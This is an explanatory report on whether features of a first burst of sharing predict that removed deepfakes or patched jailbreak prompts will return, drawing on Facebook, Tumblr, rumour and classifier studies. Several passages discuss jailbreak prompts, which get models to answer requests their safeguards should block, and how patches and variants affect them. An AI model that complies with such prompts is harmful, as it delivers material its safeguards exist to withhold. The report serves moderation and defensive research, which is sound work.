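# Do early bursts of sharing predict the return of jailbreak prompts and AI misuse content after takedowns?

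## The question and the terms it needs

Jailbreak prompts are texts that people write to make an AI model produce output that its safeguards should block. Misuse content is harmful material that people make with AI, such as sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images or videos of real people. Both spread online as people share them, much as jokes and news photographs do. To stop them, platforms delete posts, authorities close websites, and AI developers change their models so that known prompts no longer work.

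Even after those efforts, moderators have to decide which items to keep watching once sharing stops. Suppose a platform removes a deepfake on a Monday, and by Wednesday nobody there is sharing it. Somebody may have saved the file and may upload it again next month, or everyone may have lost interest. The moderator who handled the case has many other closed cases and only a few hours a week to search for returns. A forum that has deleted a jailbreak prompt faces the same problem, and so does a developer that has changed its model to defeat one.

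The usual priorities help little with that decision. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, says it prioritizes content for human review mainly by how severe the potential harm is, how quickly people are sharing the content, and how likely it is to break the rules. Once an item has been removed, nobody is sharing it and reviewers have already decided that it broke the rules. Only severity remains, and it affects how harmful a return would be rather than how likely it is.

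When a prediction about a deepfake's return is wrong, much of the harm falls on the person depicted. The UK communications regulator Ofcom, in its *Statement* (2026) on detecting intimate image abuse, lists the fear that an image might resurface as one of the things that add to victims' harm. Survivors told STV News, in *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, that they still have to search the internet for their own abuse. Many victims are private individuals without staff to do this for them. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), an analysis of AI-made intimate images on the social network X, private individuals make up nearly a quarter of the targets. That share is rough, since the labels for public status were right only 52% of the time.

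Recent law has made removal faster without settling who should watch for later uploads. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act (Congressional Record, 2025) gives a platform 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate image, real or fabricated, and requires reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". It contains no explicit duty to look out for later uploads. Platforms had a year from the signing on 19 May 2025 to set up the removal process (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission now invites complaints about platforms that miss the 48-hour deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

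The UK has gone further by aiming to prevent repeat uploads at scale instead of relying on case-by-case takedown, according to a ministerial statement of 1 June 2026 reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). Its measures, which came into force on 30 September 2026, use hash matching, which finds copies of a known file by comparing compact fingerprints of files. According to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), a match is the start of a judgement about whether the content is illegal, so moderators still have work to do. Several services have also blocked UK visitors, but people elsewhere can still use them. The measures cover intimate images, so they don't affect jailbreak prompts.

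### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that features of an item's first burst of sharing predict whether sharing will surge again after a takedown or a patch. These features are the burst's size (how many times people shared the item), its length in days, its shape (how steeply sharing rose and fell) and the number of separate copies in circulation. A takedown is the removal of a post, file, account, community or service by the platform or authority that controls it. A patch is a change to a model or its filters that stops a known jailbreak prompt from working.

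The idea comes from research on ordinary content, chiefly *Do Cascades Recur?* (2016), in which Cheng, Adamic and colleagues could often predict from such features whether a popular Facebook image or video would return. Applying it to removed content requires an extra assumption. An ordinary picture stays online between bursts, and anyone who finds the old post can share it again. After a takedown, somebody must have kept the file, want to post it again, and find a place that will let it stay up. The first burst might help predict whether all of that will happen, since many people could have saved a picture that thousands shared. But the return might instead depend on one determined uploader, about whom the first burst holds no information.

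The hypothesis concerns only whether an item returns, not when it returns or how large the new burst is. It would hold whether bigger early bursts predicted more returns or fewer, and either pattern would be equally useful. The first burst also doesn't have to cause the second. A moderator can use a warning sign without knowing why it works, although a sign without a known cause is more likely to fail when platforms or users change their habits.

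### One item from first post to return

In an invented example, an account on a social network posts a fake nude image of a town councillor on day 1. Some followers reshare it, and some of their followers do too. All of this person-to-person sharing is the image's *cascade*. Daily shares climb to 400 on day 4 and fall to a few by day 10. This spike around a peak day, clearly above the item's average level, is a *burst*.

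During the first week, one user downloads the picture and uploads it again instead of pressing the share button. The new upload is a *copy*. Unlike a reshare, which points back to an existing post, a copy can stay up after the original is removed. Another user crops the picture and adds a border. The original, the copy and the cropped version are a *family*, a group of copies and close variants that counts as one item.

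On day 45 an account with a large following posts the picture again, and sharing reaches 180 in a day. Nobody had removed the picture, so this second burst is a *recurrence*. On day 60 the councillor learns of the image, the platform deletes every version it can find, and sharing stops. On day 90 somebody who kept the file uploads it again, and sharing reaches 220 in a day. This burst is a *resurgence* because it follows a takedown. The term also covers a renewed burst after a ban or a patch. Cheng and colleagues use "resurgence" more loosely, for any return to popularity, so their figures on it describe what this report calls recurrence.

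Deciding what counts as a burst takes a numerical rule. Cheng and colleagues count the reshares on each day and call a day a peak if it passes these tests:

- It has at least 10 reshares, and at least twice the item's mean daily number.
- No day within a week on either side has more.
- Between two neighbouring peaks, daily reshares drop below half the height of the lower peak.

The burst then extends from the peak in both directions for as long as the daily count stays above the mean. If the councillor's picture is shared 3,000 times over 120 days, its mean is 25 shares a day and a peak must have at least 50. The days with 400, 180 and 220 shares all count as peaks, provided that sharing fell below 90 a day at some point between each peak and the next.

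The rule suits a busy social network, but parts of it fit removed content badly. A takedown forces sharing down, so the required drop between peaks is caused by moderators and isn't a measure of public interest. The mean also depends on how long the item is tracked. If the councillor's picture had gone unshared from day 120 to the end of the year, its mean would have fallen to about 8 shares a day, and a day with 17 shares would have been high enough to count as a peak. In a small private chat group, an item that every member has seen may not reach even 10 shares in a day.

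Researchers must also choose where a family ends. Cheng and colleagues grouped near-identical images, allowing for small differences in size, compression and borders. The US Act refers only to identical copies. Ofcom describes hash matching as catching the "same or similar versions" of an image. The cropped picture of the councillor is a new item under the strictest definition, and its first burst has yet to happen. Under the looser definitions, its spread after day 60 would be a resurgence. Two researchers could therefore report different rates of return for the same events. A second fake generated from scratch is even harder to classify, because it isn't a copy of the first file, although for the councillor the abuse has continued.

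Text raises the same difficulty. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) sorted the jailbreak prompts they had collected into groups of related texts, which they call "jailbreak communities". In this report, those groups are families, and "community" always means a group of people.

### A tool and a finished product

The councillor's picture does its damage by being seen. In Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), a post about how the company measures its moderation, the formula for this is simple:

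Total impact = views of violating content × impact per view

Facebook could count views but conceded that it could not measure the impact of different kinds of content on one numerical scale. Even for a single picture, the impact per view can vary a great deal. Thirty views by the councillor's colleagues may do more harm than thousands by strangers. Still, more sharing generally leads to more views, and more views mean more harm, so a burst of sharing is a fair warning that harm will rise sharply.

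A jailbreak prompt causes harm when someone gives it to a model, the model answers a request it should have refused, and someone uses the answer. Reading the prompt harms nobody, so a formula like Facebook's would have to count attempts instead of views, then multiply them by the attack success rate (the share of forbidden requests that a model answers when a given prompt is used) and by the harm that each answer does. One person can save a prompt and use it privately a thousand times without adding any shares to its cascade. A prompt that no longer works can also spread to thousands of people who pass it on out of curiosity or because they have not tried it.

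For a jailbreak prompt, a return of sharing is separate from a return of danger, because the prompt's effect depends on which models people can use and whether their owners have changed them, which can happen overnight. The same prompt may fail against one company's model and work against another's. Once an image exists, its effect no longer depends on a model, only on whether someone can open the file.

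Prompts also spread differently because the easiest way to pass on text is to copy and paste it, often with changes. Each paste is a new copy in the sense defined above, so counting reshares of the original post would miss much of a prompt's cascade. The number of copies may also be close to the number of shares. A feature that separates two kinds of sharing on Facebook could therefore be largely redundant on a prompt forum.

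The legal meaning of "deepfake" also differs slightly from the everyday one. The US Act covers a "digital forgery" only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell it from an authentic picture. "Misuse content" is a wider term that includes crude fakes that fool no one, because they can still humiliate the person shown and can spread and return like any other image.

### Removing a post, closing a service, patching a model

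Removing a post makes one copy of an item unavailable at one address. Closing a community or service shuts a place where people find the content and one another. Patching a model changes what a prompt can do but leaves every copy of its text where it was.

Removal and closure are both takedowns, but they select items differently. Platforms tend to remove posts that somebody has noticed, and people notice popular posts more, so removed items are likely to have had larger first bursts than the items moderators miss. A closure takes down everything on the site, regardless of popularity. For example, MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, cite an earlier count of 48,734 posts there. Authorities can also force a closure,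 as the US Justice Department did in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*.

A patch has no direct effect on a finished image. It may stop people from making the next one, but the councillor's picture would still circulate. All three interventions can therefore apply to prompts, but only two can apply to finished images. That gives five situations in which to ask about a return, and an answer for one may not hold for the others. Deleting a forum post doesn't stop the prompt from working for people who saved it. Patching the model removes the reason to save it, at least for people who use that model, and may also send them looking for a variant that still works.

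Patches are also harder to date than takedowns. Outsiders can see that a post has been deleted or a site has closed, but a developer may change a model without announcing what it has blocked. Outsiders then have to infer the patch from the model's behaviour, as Shen and colleagues did when they suspected an undisclosed safeguard in a November 2023 version of ChatGPT.

### What would count as an answer

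Convincing evidence that early bursts predict return would require a collection of families whose first bursts were recorded before the intervention, with a known date for the takedown or patch and a long enough follow-up. Features of the first bursts would then have to rank the families that came back above those that did not, and do so better than both chance and a simple rule that any moderator could apply without a study, such as watching whatever people had shared most. A negative result from a large and well-observed collection would also be useful, since platforms could then spend the effort elsewhere.

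Two things can spoil a test of whether early bursts predict returns. First, a takedown during the first burst cuts short its size and length, so those measurements partly reflect how fast the moderators acted. Second, an item may return on another service or in a closed group where researchers don't see it, and they then wrongly record it as gone for good. Studies therefore need to report which places the researchers watched, and for how long.

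There is evidence of this quality for ordinary memes but hardly any for removed content. The Facebook study used more than five billion reshares of images over a year. It excluded all deleted images, videos, users and pages, so it provides evidence about recurrence but not resurgence. By comparison, the jailbreak collection of Shen and colleagues contains 1,405 prompts.

Some of that gap comes from the nature of the material. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts and contributors on three websites but, for ethical reasons, collected no images or videos, so their data can show how busy a forum was but not whether a particular picture returned. A fuller check of the labels in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* would have exposed more researchers to potentially harmful content. The platforms that remove the material are better able than outsiders to follow a single family from its first burst,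 through the takedown, to a possible return.

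## How shared content comes back

The largest study of returning content, by Cheng and colleagues, covers only content that nobody had deleted. The researchers used 2014 Facebook data on a set of videos and about 5.2 billion reshares of images, and sorted the images into 76,301 clusters of near-identical copies.

Leaving out deleted items may have shifted the measured rates of return, because images that drew complaints or that their uploaders regretted were more likely to be missing from the data than innocuous ones. The missing images might have come back more often than the rest, because people who share forbidden material can be stubborn, or less often, because those people risk losing their accounts. The Facebook figures don't show which.

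The images that remained had a mean of about 68,000 reshares per cluster (total reshares divided by the number of clusters), more than twenty times the 3,000 shares of the invented councillor's picture. Most deepfakes of private people and most jailbreak prompts will be shared far less than these images were.

### Counting returns

How often content comes back depends on the definition of a burst. Suppose people share the councillor's picture 3,000 times in 60 days, a mean of 50 a day. A day then counts as a peak if it has at least 100 shares, twice the mean, so days with 400 and 120 shares both count. If those days are more than a week apart and sharing falls below 60 a day, half the smaller peak, at some point between them, the picture has recurred.

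A second peak of 90 would not count, even after a month with no sharing, because the rule compares each day with the item's own history. A modest return of a popular picture can therefore go unrecorded and do the councillor real harm.

For small items, the rule can err in the other direction by counting false peaks. If people shared something five times a day on average all year, random variation alone would bring about one day in thirty to 10 shares or more. Several of those days could count as separate peaks even though interest never changed. Using the rule on a small forum would require a higher threshold, or a test of whether chance could explain the peaks.

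By this rule, 59% of the image memes and 33% of the videos recurred. Among those first seen in 2014, 40% of the image memes and 30% of the videos did. Images already circulating when the year began had already lasted for some time, which probably explains much of the difference. The lower figures are a better guide for new items, though they may be slightly too low. Bursts were typically about a month apart, so if an image first peaked in mid-December, any return would usually have come after the data ended, a problem statisticians call *censoring*.

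The closest thing to a replication is a study of Tumblr, a blogging platform where users "reblog" one another's posts. In *On the Virality of Animated GIFs on Tumblr*, Jang, Song and Kim (2021) took posts from March to September 2016 and followed their reblogs until December. They used a looser version of the Facebook rule, accepting peaks of as few as 7 reblogs and comparing each peak with the five days on either side.

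| Platform and type of content | Share that recurred | Time between bursts or peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook images, 2014 | 59% (40% of those first seen that year) | about a month |
| Facebook videos, 2014 | 33% (30% of those first seen that year) | about a month |
| Tumblr photos, 2016 | 24% | 29 days |
| Tumblr animated GIFs, 2016 | 36% | 28 days |
| Tumblr videos, 2016 | 30% | 33 days |

The Tumblr percentages presumably cover only posts that peaked at least once. They can't cover all posts, because photos averaged 0.30 peaks each, and if 24% of them had peaked at least twice, the average would have been 0.48 or more. Limiting the group this way is sensible, since a post can't have a second burst without a first, but it makes recurrence sound more common than it is among posts in general.

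The two studies also measured recurrence differently. Cheng and colleagues pooled all the copies of an image on Facebook, whereas Jang and colleagues traced the reblogs of each original Tumblr post separately. If two copies of a picture each peaked once, a month apart, Cheng and colleagues would count one recurring image, but Jang and colleagues would count no recurring posts. Pooling may therefore explain part of the higher recurrence rate for images on Facebook. The Tumblr result also shows that a single post can come back without anybody uploading it again. Deleting the post would prevent only this kind of return.

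The similarity between the gaps is more striking because the studies covered different platforms and years. If removed content returned after similar gaps, which nobody has shown, a moderator who watched for a week after sharing stopped would miss most returns. Neither study could measure a gap of several years, so the true average may be longer.

### Appeal and copies

Cheng and colleagues concluded that recurrence depends mainly on how appealing the content is, which its early popularity reveals. A picture with broad appeal can spread to more groups. An in-joke from one school runs out of people who understand it, but a joke about school in general can start spreading again among people who have never met the first sharers.

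The recurrence rate rose with popularity to a peak at about 100,000 reshares, then fell for larger cascades. The burst rule may explain part of the rise among the smallest items, because an item with fewer than 20 reshares can't have two peaks of 10. The rule is less likely to explain the fall among the largest items, because its thresholds for large items grow in proportion to each item's volume.

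Data from Tumblr offer some support for the idea that reaching new people matters. Jang and colleagues counted reblogs by people who did not already follow the user they reblogged from. Posts with more of these reblogs had more peaks, and GIFs, which recurred most, averaged nearly 8 of them, against fewer than 3 for photos and videos. But GIFs also had larger cascades. Reblogs by non-followers amounted to about a third of the average cascade's size for both GIFs and photos, yet photos recurred least. The total amount of sharing may therefore explain the pattern just as well as a special ability to reach strangers does.

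New copies are the second driver that Cheng and colleagues identified. They counted 2,277 copies per cascade where an image recurred and 93 where it did not. A new upload can reach people who never saw the original, when the original is too far down for anyone to find. But the difference doesn't prove that copies cause returns, because later bursts also prompt people to make copies, and a count over an image's whole life includes those. For prediction, the relevant count is the number of copies that existed when the first burst ended.

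A study of AI-generated videos suggests how much attention a repost can get. *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition* (2026) compared face fingerprints from 1,548 short clips about football and found 124 groups of reused content, 71 of which spread across more than one known account. At the median, the second post in a group drew 29% as many views a day as the first, and 11% as many likes.

Those figures are relative to each account's follower count. If views rise in proportion to followers, a repost by an account with about three and a half times as many followers as the first could match the clip's original daily views. The reposting account's size may therefore matter more than the loss of novelty, and nobody can tell that size from the first burst. The drop may occur because viewers have already seen the clip, because the platform shows duplicates to fewer people, or because accounts that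 copy others are worse at attracting attention.

### Running out of audience

According to Cheng and colleagues, recurrence falls among the largest cascades because they have already reached most of the people who were interested. A hugely popular picture leaves only a small *unexposed audience*, the people who would share it but have not yet seen it.

The researchers tested this explanation in a simulation on a real social network. Each simulated person starts out susceptible to an item, may catch it from a friend, shares it, and then becomes resistant. Epidemiologists model infections such as measles in the same way. The simulation reproduced the patterns in the Facebook data, including the decline among the most popular items.

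A simpler version of the model shows where the decline comes from. Imagine a crowd in which anyone can pass the item to anyone else. The *branching number*, n*, is the average number of further posts that one post directly causes, measured here before anybody has become resistant. If n* is below 1, the item never takes off. If it is above 1, sharing grows until so many people are resistant that each new post causes fewer than one more. The fraction of the crowd who never catch the item, s, then satisfies this equation:

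s = e^(−n* × (1 − s))

For an item with n* = 1.2, s is about 0.69, so 69% of the crowd are still available when the burst ends. For an item with n* = 2, only about 20% are. If somebody then uploads a new copy, each post of it can spread only to the people who remain, so it causes n* × s further posts on average. This is 0.82 for the first item and 0.41 for the second. Because both numbers are below 1, the new copy soon stops spreading.

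In this crowd, a completed burst always leaves too few susceptible people for another, whatever the value of n*. A new copy can therefore bring the item back only if interest rises or the remaining susceptible people are unevenly spread.

A rise in interest helps the milder item far more. For a new copy to take off, the milder item's n* would have to rise by just over a fifth, from 1.2 to about 1.46, while the stronger item's would have to rise from 2 to about 4.9. If the councillor in the example ran for Parliament, a picture that had done moderately well among local people might well revive, but one that nearly everybody had seen would need a much larger rise in interest. This is one possible explanation for the pattern on Facebook, where items of middling popularity returned most.

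These calculations assume that the burst ended on its own. If a takedown stopped it halfway through, more people would remain unexposed than the formula implies. The calculations also assume that nobody shares the same thing twice, but people probably do reshare a favourite joke, and they are even more likely to reshare a jailbreak prompt they find useful.

### Separate groups

Real audiences are clustered in families, workplaces, language groups and fan communities, with many ties inside each group and few between them. An item can run out of new people to reach in one group without having reached the next.

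Almanza, Lattanzi and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Peaks, a Model for Recurring Cascades*, proved mathematically that well-defined clusters in a network are enough to produce recurrence. When they applied a standard model of how information spreads to such a network, it produced several peaks with quiet periods between them. They found the same behaviour in experiments on several social networks.

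In a hypothetical example of how content can come back, two large groups of friends have only a few ties between them. A picture spreads through the first group in ten days, and partway through, one person in the second group shares it. Sharing in the second group doubles daily from that single post, so it takes eight days to reach 256 posts a day. By then the first group has lost interest. Total sharing therefore has two peaks, even though nobody uploaded a new copy and nothing happened in the news.

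With such fast growth, the lull lasts only days. Clustering can also explain the month-long lulls that were typical on Facebook, but only if the picture crosses between groups late, spreads slowly at first, or passes through a series of small groups whose activity is too slight to register as a burst.

Almanza and colleagues prove that clusters are sufficient to produce recurrence, but their proof doesn't show how much of the recurrence on Facebook clusters caused. Copies, clusters and exhaustion also interact. For example, a copy will probably fail to spread in a group that has already seen the picture, but may start a burst in one that hasn't.

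Clusters both support and complicate this report's hypothesis. A strong first burst in one group is a sign that the picture might do well in similar groups, but it doesn't show how many such groups exist or whether anyone connects them. The platform may be able to work that out from its map of who knows whom, but a researcher who sees only daily share counts can't.

### News, edits and returning rumours

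Rumours give a closer view of what starts a second burst, because their wording often shows what changed. In Taiwan, users of the messaging app LINE can forward suspicious messages to a fact-checking bot. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Rumors on a Closed Platform during COVID-19*, analysed 114,124 of the longer messages that users reported between January and July 2020. They grouped two messages together if, roughly, the words they shared made up at least 40% of the words in the longer one. Messages in the same group can therefore differ much more than Facebook's near-identical images.

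One message warned people not to leave home. Users reported it 2,119 times in three and a half months, with peaks on 22 February, 16 March, 2 April and 6 April. The last came the day after a four-day holiday weekend, when crowds at tourist sites had made people fear a new outbreak. (Under the Facebook rule the two April peaks would count as one, since they were only four days apart.)

People kept changing the text to keep it current. The advice was at first to wait until the Lantern Festival in February, then until March, and later until a festival in June. From 1 April, every reported version attributed the advice to Chen Shih-chung, the head of Taiwan's epidemic command centre, instead of to a well-known Chinese doctor. Reports peaked on 2 April.

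A second message, a list of precautions for a "critical period", followed the news even more closely. Reports jumped to 394 on 17 February, two days after Taiwan's first COVID-19 death. They reached 543 on 19 March, the day after Chen answered questions in the legislature, and 280 of those reports contained a version that quoted him. The Taiwan FactCheck Center had debunked the message on 15 February, before either peak.

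Wang and colleagues concluded that major events and changes of content affected the rumours' popularity more than fact-checks did, but their data can't show this conclusively. Reports to a bot measure how many people found a message suspicious, which may differ from how many shared it. Reports of the stay-at-home message were highest on the day the health ministry publicly called it false, and the announcement itself may have prompted people to report it. The researchers also chose these rumours because they were large. Fact-checks leave every copy on people's phones, so even the clearest recurrences are weak evidence of what would have happened after a removal.

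Editing can also help a message reach a new audience. Two messages about drinking salt water to prevent infection circulated separately until somebody combined them on 27 March, and the merged text went viral within days. In April users reported translations into English, Indonesian, Filipino and Tibetan, which could reach people who could not read the original. *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked* (2021) describes common themes emerging in many countries, with fact-checkers debunking some claims several times. That fits the idea of separate audiences, although people in two countries can also invent the same false cure independently.

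Some researchers have suspected that false stories are especially likely to return. Shin and colleagues followed 17 political rumours on Twitter for 13 months around the 2012 US presidential election. Most of the false ones repeated periodically and the true ones did not, according to *The diffusion of misinformation on social media* (2019), a summary of their work. The rumours also surged around Election Day, which again suggests that events affect when rumours spread. But 17 rumours are too few to separate the effect of falsehood from the effects of other differences between them.

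A larger test found a much weaker link. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter*, counted the peaks in about two million tweets on 123 stories. Some stories peaked once and others as many as 31 times. Ambiguous stories, which mixed truth with falsehood, returned more often than clearly true or false ones. A statistical model based on ambiguity alone was 6.6 times as likely as one based on falsehood alone. But only nine stories had a mixed rating, so even this result rests on few cases.

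The best model from Kauk and colleagues explained less than 7% of the variation in the number of peaks, so knowing whether a story is true, false or somewhere in between helps very little in predicting how often it will return. They also argue, as background, that simple epidemic models often miss the erratic peaks in social media data because outside influences cause many of them. They did not measure those influences.

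### When only the topic returns

A claim can come back even when no old post does. *"Born in Rome" or "Sleeping Beauty"* (2022), a study of hashtags on the Chinese platform Weibo, gives an example. In July 2020 a user posted a hashtag about the celebrity Yang Mi dancing on television, to go with a trailer for the show. Nobody reposted it. When the programme aired a week later, someone used the same hashtag for new content about the broadcast, and the hashtag reached the site's list of popular searches.

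This distinction limits what we can learn from studies of topics, including the most recent. For *Measuring Time-Horizon Engagement Effectiveness* (2026), Rushing, Anderson and colleagues collected up to 50 YouTube videos on each of 37 topics, 19 of them debunked claims such as the moon-landing hoax. They divided time into quarters and looked for topics that went quiet for at least two quarters and then became active again. All 19 debunked claims did so at least twice.

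Ordinary topics returned as well, which makes the result less impressive. The Super Bowl halftime show returned eight times and solar eclipses seven. Even the Harlem Shake, a dance craze that the researchers chose as an example of a dead fad, returned five times. Its 50 videos spanned 17.6 years, or about 70 quarters, so some quarters had to be empty. Some of the quiet periods must therefore come from the small sample.

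Rushing and colleagues checked their method against daily visits to the matching Wikipedia articles. Returns in those visits coincided with bursts far more often than expected by chance, but the two sources often disagreed about how much a topic had returned. The researchers advise using dated records of audience activity for claims about re-emergence. A test of removed content should follow that advice, because a video's upload date doesn't show when people watched or shared it.

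The shape of a burst may also depend partly on its topic. *Peak-DNA* (2026) reports that attention to each of five broad subjects peaked repeatedly, and that peaks within a subject rose and fell in similar ways. If that holds for individual posts too, the steepness of a first burst might be more useful for identifying the kind of content than for predicting which of two similar deepfakes will return.

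Rushing and colleagues list recommendation systems, deliberate amplification and outside events among the plausible causes of renewed attention, but they tested none of them. A recommendation system can show people an old video they would never have searched for. A coordinated group can wait for a good moment to repost an old claim. Both would create a second burst that had little to do with the first, unless the system or the group picked items because they had done well before. In that case, early popularity would predict returns even though ordinary users had not revived anything.

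The studies of recurrence on Facebook and Tumblr can't separate these causes because they measured only what people shared. Separating them would require records of how often the platform displayed each post, and to whom, in the days before the second burst. Without those records, researchers also may not be able to tell why the first burst ended. Sharing falls when everyone who is interested has seen a picture, and it also falls when the platform stops showing it. The daily counts can look identical, but only in the second case are there still many interested people who haven't seen the picture.

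## Predicting a second burst from the first

Cheng and colleagues used the Facebook data to train classifiers for three prediction tasks, although the data don't show what causes a second burst. The first task was to predict whether a meme would burst again. The other two covered only memes that did, and were to predict whether the second burst would be relatively large and whether it would come late.

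In each task, the researchers split the memes evenly, so that guessing would be right half the time. For the first task, they took equal numbers of recurring and non-recurring image memes, 40,912 in all. For size, they divided the size of the second burst by that of the first and split the memes at the median ratio, 0.28. For timing, they split them at the median gap, 14 days. The average gap is longer, about a month, because a minority of gaps are very long.

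The classifiers used only features of the first burst, in four groups:

- The seven temporal features cover the number of days and reshares before and after the peak, the height of the peak, and the steepness of the rise and the fall.
- The five demographic features are the sharers' age and gender, and how varied they were in age, gender and country.
- The six network features include the number of friendships and follows among the sharers, and the number of people whom their posts could have reached.
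- The eight multiple-copy features include the number of copies, how evenly the reshares were spread across them, and how many came from pages (the accounts of brands, organizations and celebrities).

The researchers used a random forest, a method that trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their votes. A random forest can represent a pattern in which moderately popular memes are more likely to recur than very popular or unpopular ones. Logistic regression can't easily do this because it gives each feature one fixed weight, and it performed worse. To test the forest on memes it had not seen, the researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, in which they divided the memes into ten parts and tested each part with a forest trained on the other nine.

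The main reported measure is AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Task | Image memes | Videos | Single copies of images | Single copies of videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a second burst comes | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Whether it is relatively large | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
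| Whether it comes late | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The timing of the second burst was the hardest thing to predict. For image memes, the classifier was right 56% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A moderator with a similar tool might learn which items to watch but would have little idea when to watch them.

### Many copies and long bursts

On the first task, temporal features alone gave an AUC of 0.74 for image memes. Adding demographic features raised it to 0.78, network features to 0.81, and multiple-copy features to 0.89. Multiple-copy features were also the strongest group by themselves, at 0.82.

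The best single predictor of whether a meme would return was the number of reshares per copy, with an AUC of 0.78. Memes with fewer reshares per copy were more likely to return. In the first burst of a recurring meme, the most popular copy accounted for 72% of the reshares on average, compared with 93% for memes that did not recur. A meme that many people had uploaded separately was therefore more likely to return than one shared almost entirely from a single post.

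Longer first bursts also predicted recurrence. They lasted 9.3 days on average for recurring memes and 6.9 days for the others, and the number of days on either side of the peak gave an AUC of 0.63. Size was a weaker predictor. The first bursts of recurring memes were about two and a half times as large on average, but no size feature alone had an AUC above 0.59. A few huge cascades can raise an average, and the very largest cascades recurred less often. A moderator who watched only the most-shared memes would have done poorly at predicting which of these memes would return.

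Just two features, reshares per copy and the steepness of the decline after the peak, together reached 0.81. A useful predictor of recurrence might therefore be quite simple, though it would require counting the copies.

Videos had far fewer copies than image memes, which may explain their lower AUC. But the classifier did almost as well on single copies of images as on whole families, even though it had no other copies to count. Network features were the strongest group for single copies, with an AUC of 0.84. Images were more likely to return if they had spread between friends than if pages had broadcast them to followers. On Facebook, then, data on who was connected to whom could largely make up for the missing copy features.

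The burst rule may have helped the classifiers. It uses each item's mean over the whole observation period, so the measured length of a first burst depends slightly on what happened later. A moderator working in real time would have to use the mean up to that point, which could make the predictions less accurate.

### From a balanced test to a list of alarms

The classifier for image memes was right 82% of the time, but half the memes in its test set recurred. In practice, the share of predicted recurrences that are correct depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all items that recur.

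The calculation needs the classifier's sensitivity, which is the share of returning items it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of non-returning items it does not flag. Cheng and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which on a balanced set is the average of the two. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 items, assuming that both are 82% and do not change with the base rate.

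| Base rate | Returning items flagged | Other items flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.82 × 400 = 328 | 0.18 × 600 = 108 | 328 of 436, or 75% |
| 18% | 0.82 × 180 ≈ 148 | 0.18 × 820 ≈ 148 | 148 of 296, or 50% |
| 5% | 0.82 × 50 = 41 | 0.18 × 950 = 171 | 41 of 212, or 19% |
| 1% | 0.82 × 10 ≈ 8 | 0.18 × 990 ≈ 178 | 8 of 186, or 4% |

The first row uses the recurrence rate for image memes that were new in 2014, and the second uses the rate for single copies of images. The last two rows are illustrations, because nobody knows the base rate for removed deepfakes or patched prompts.

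Assuming equal sensitivity and specificity affects the estimate somewhat. The study also reports an F1 score of 0.81, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. Together with the accuracy, this score suggests a sensitivity of about 77% and a specificity of about 87%. At a 5% base rate, about 24% of alarms would then be correct instead of 19%, so most would still be false.

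A list with many false alarms can still be useful. At a 5% base rate, a moderator who checked 212 items at random would expect to find about 11 that return, while the 212 flagged items would include 41. Whether finding those 41 justifies 171 wasted searches depends on how long a search takes and how much harm a missed return would do.

The base rate could also be far below 5%. In *Attentional DoS*, Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied posts on X that the platform classified as Japanese and that drew at least 1,000 reactions. Only about 0.1% of these posts received any reaction after the seventh day. If one post in a thousand had a second burst after that day, only about one alarm in 220 would be right, under the same assumptions. But a re-uploaded picture counts as a new post in the 0.1% figure, so the rate for whole families may be much higher.

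Moderators could cut false alarms by acting only on the highest scores, but they would then miss more returns. Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how severe this trade-off can be in *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals*. Their model predicts which Reddit posts will be among roughly the top tenth in their communities, using mainly the text and basic facts about the post. Although its AUC is 0.836, only 6,079 of its 19,044 alarms (32%) were correct at the threshold the researchers chose, and it found 53% of the viral posts. At a stricter threshold, 71% of its alarms were correct, but it found fewer than 3% of the viral posts.

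### The limits of forecasting popularity

Researchers have long disagreed about how predictable sharing is. Two years before the recurrence study, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, tried a simpler forecast with 150,572 Facebook photos. They used a photo's first five reshares to predict whether it would reach ten.

They chose doubling because almost all cascades are small. A forecaster who always answered "small" would nearly always be right about final size and would have learned nothing. Doubling avoids this problem because cascade sizes roughly follow a power law. Of the cascades that reach size k, the share that go on to reach at least size x is

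(k / x)^(α − 1)

where α describes how quickly large cascades become rare. On Facebook, α was about 2, so half of the cascades that reached size k also reached 2k. Whatever the value of k, guessing was right half the time.

The classifier was right 80% of the time, with an AUC of 0.877. Temporal features alone reached an AUC of 0.870, whereas features of the photo and its caption reached only 0.582. Accuracy rose to 93% when the researchers compared only the top quarter of cascades with the bottom quarter, because this left out the hard cases in the middle. *From Veracity to Diffusion* (2025) similarly notes that the task is balanced if the top half of posts count as viral, but becomes a search for rare events if only the top few per cent do.

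Cascades started by ordinary users were harder to predict (just under 70% accuracy) than those started by pages (above 80%). If individuals post most jailbreak prompts, the lower figure is probably the better guide, though it measures accuracy in predicting a cascade's growth, not its return.

Growth and recurrence also have different predictors. Photos whose first reshares came quickly were more likely to double. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a similar result from Last.fm, Flickr, Goodreads and Twitter, where the speed of early spread almost entirely determined how predictable popularity was. Long bursts and many copies, by contrast, predicted recurrence. A platform's existing tool for detecting content that is about to become popular might therefore be poor at predicting what will return.

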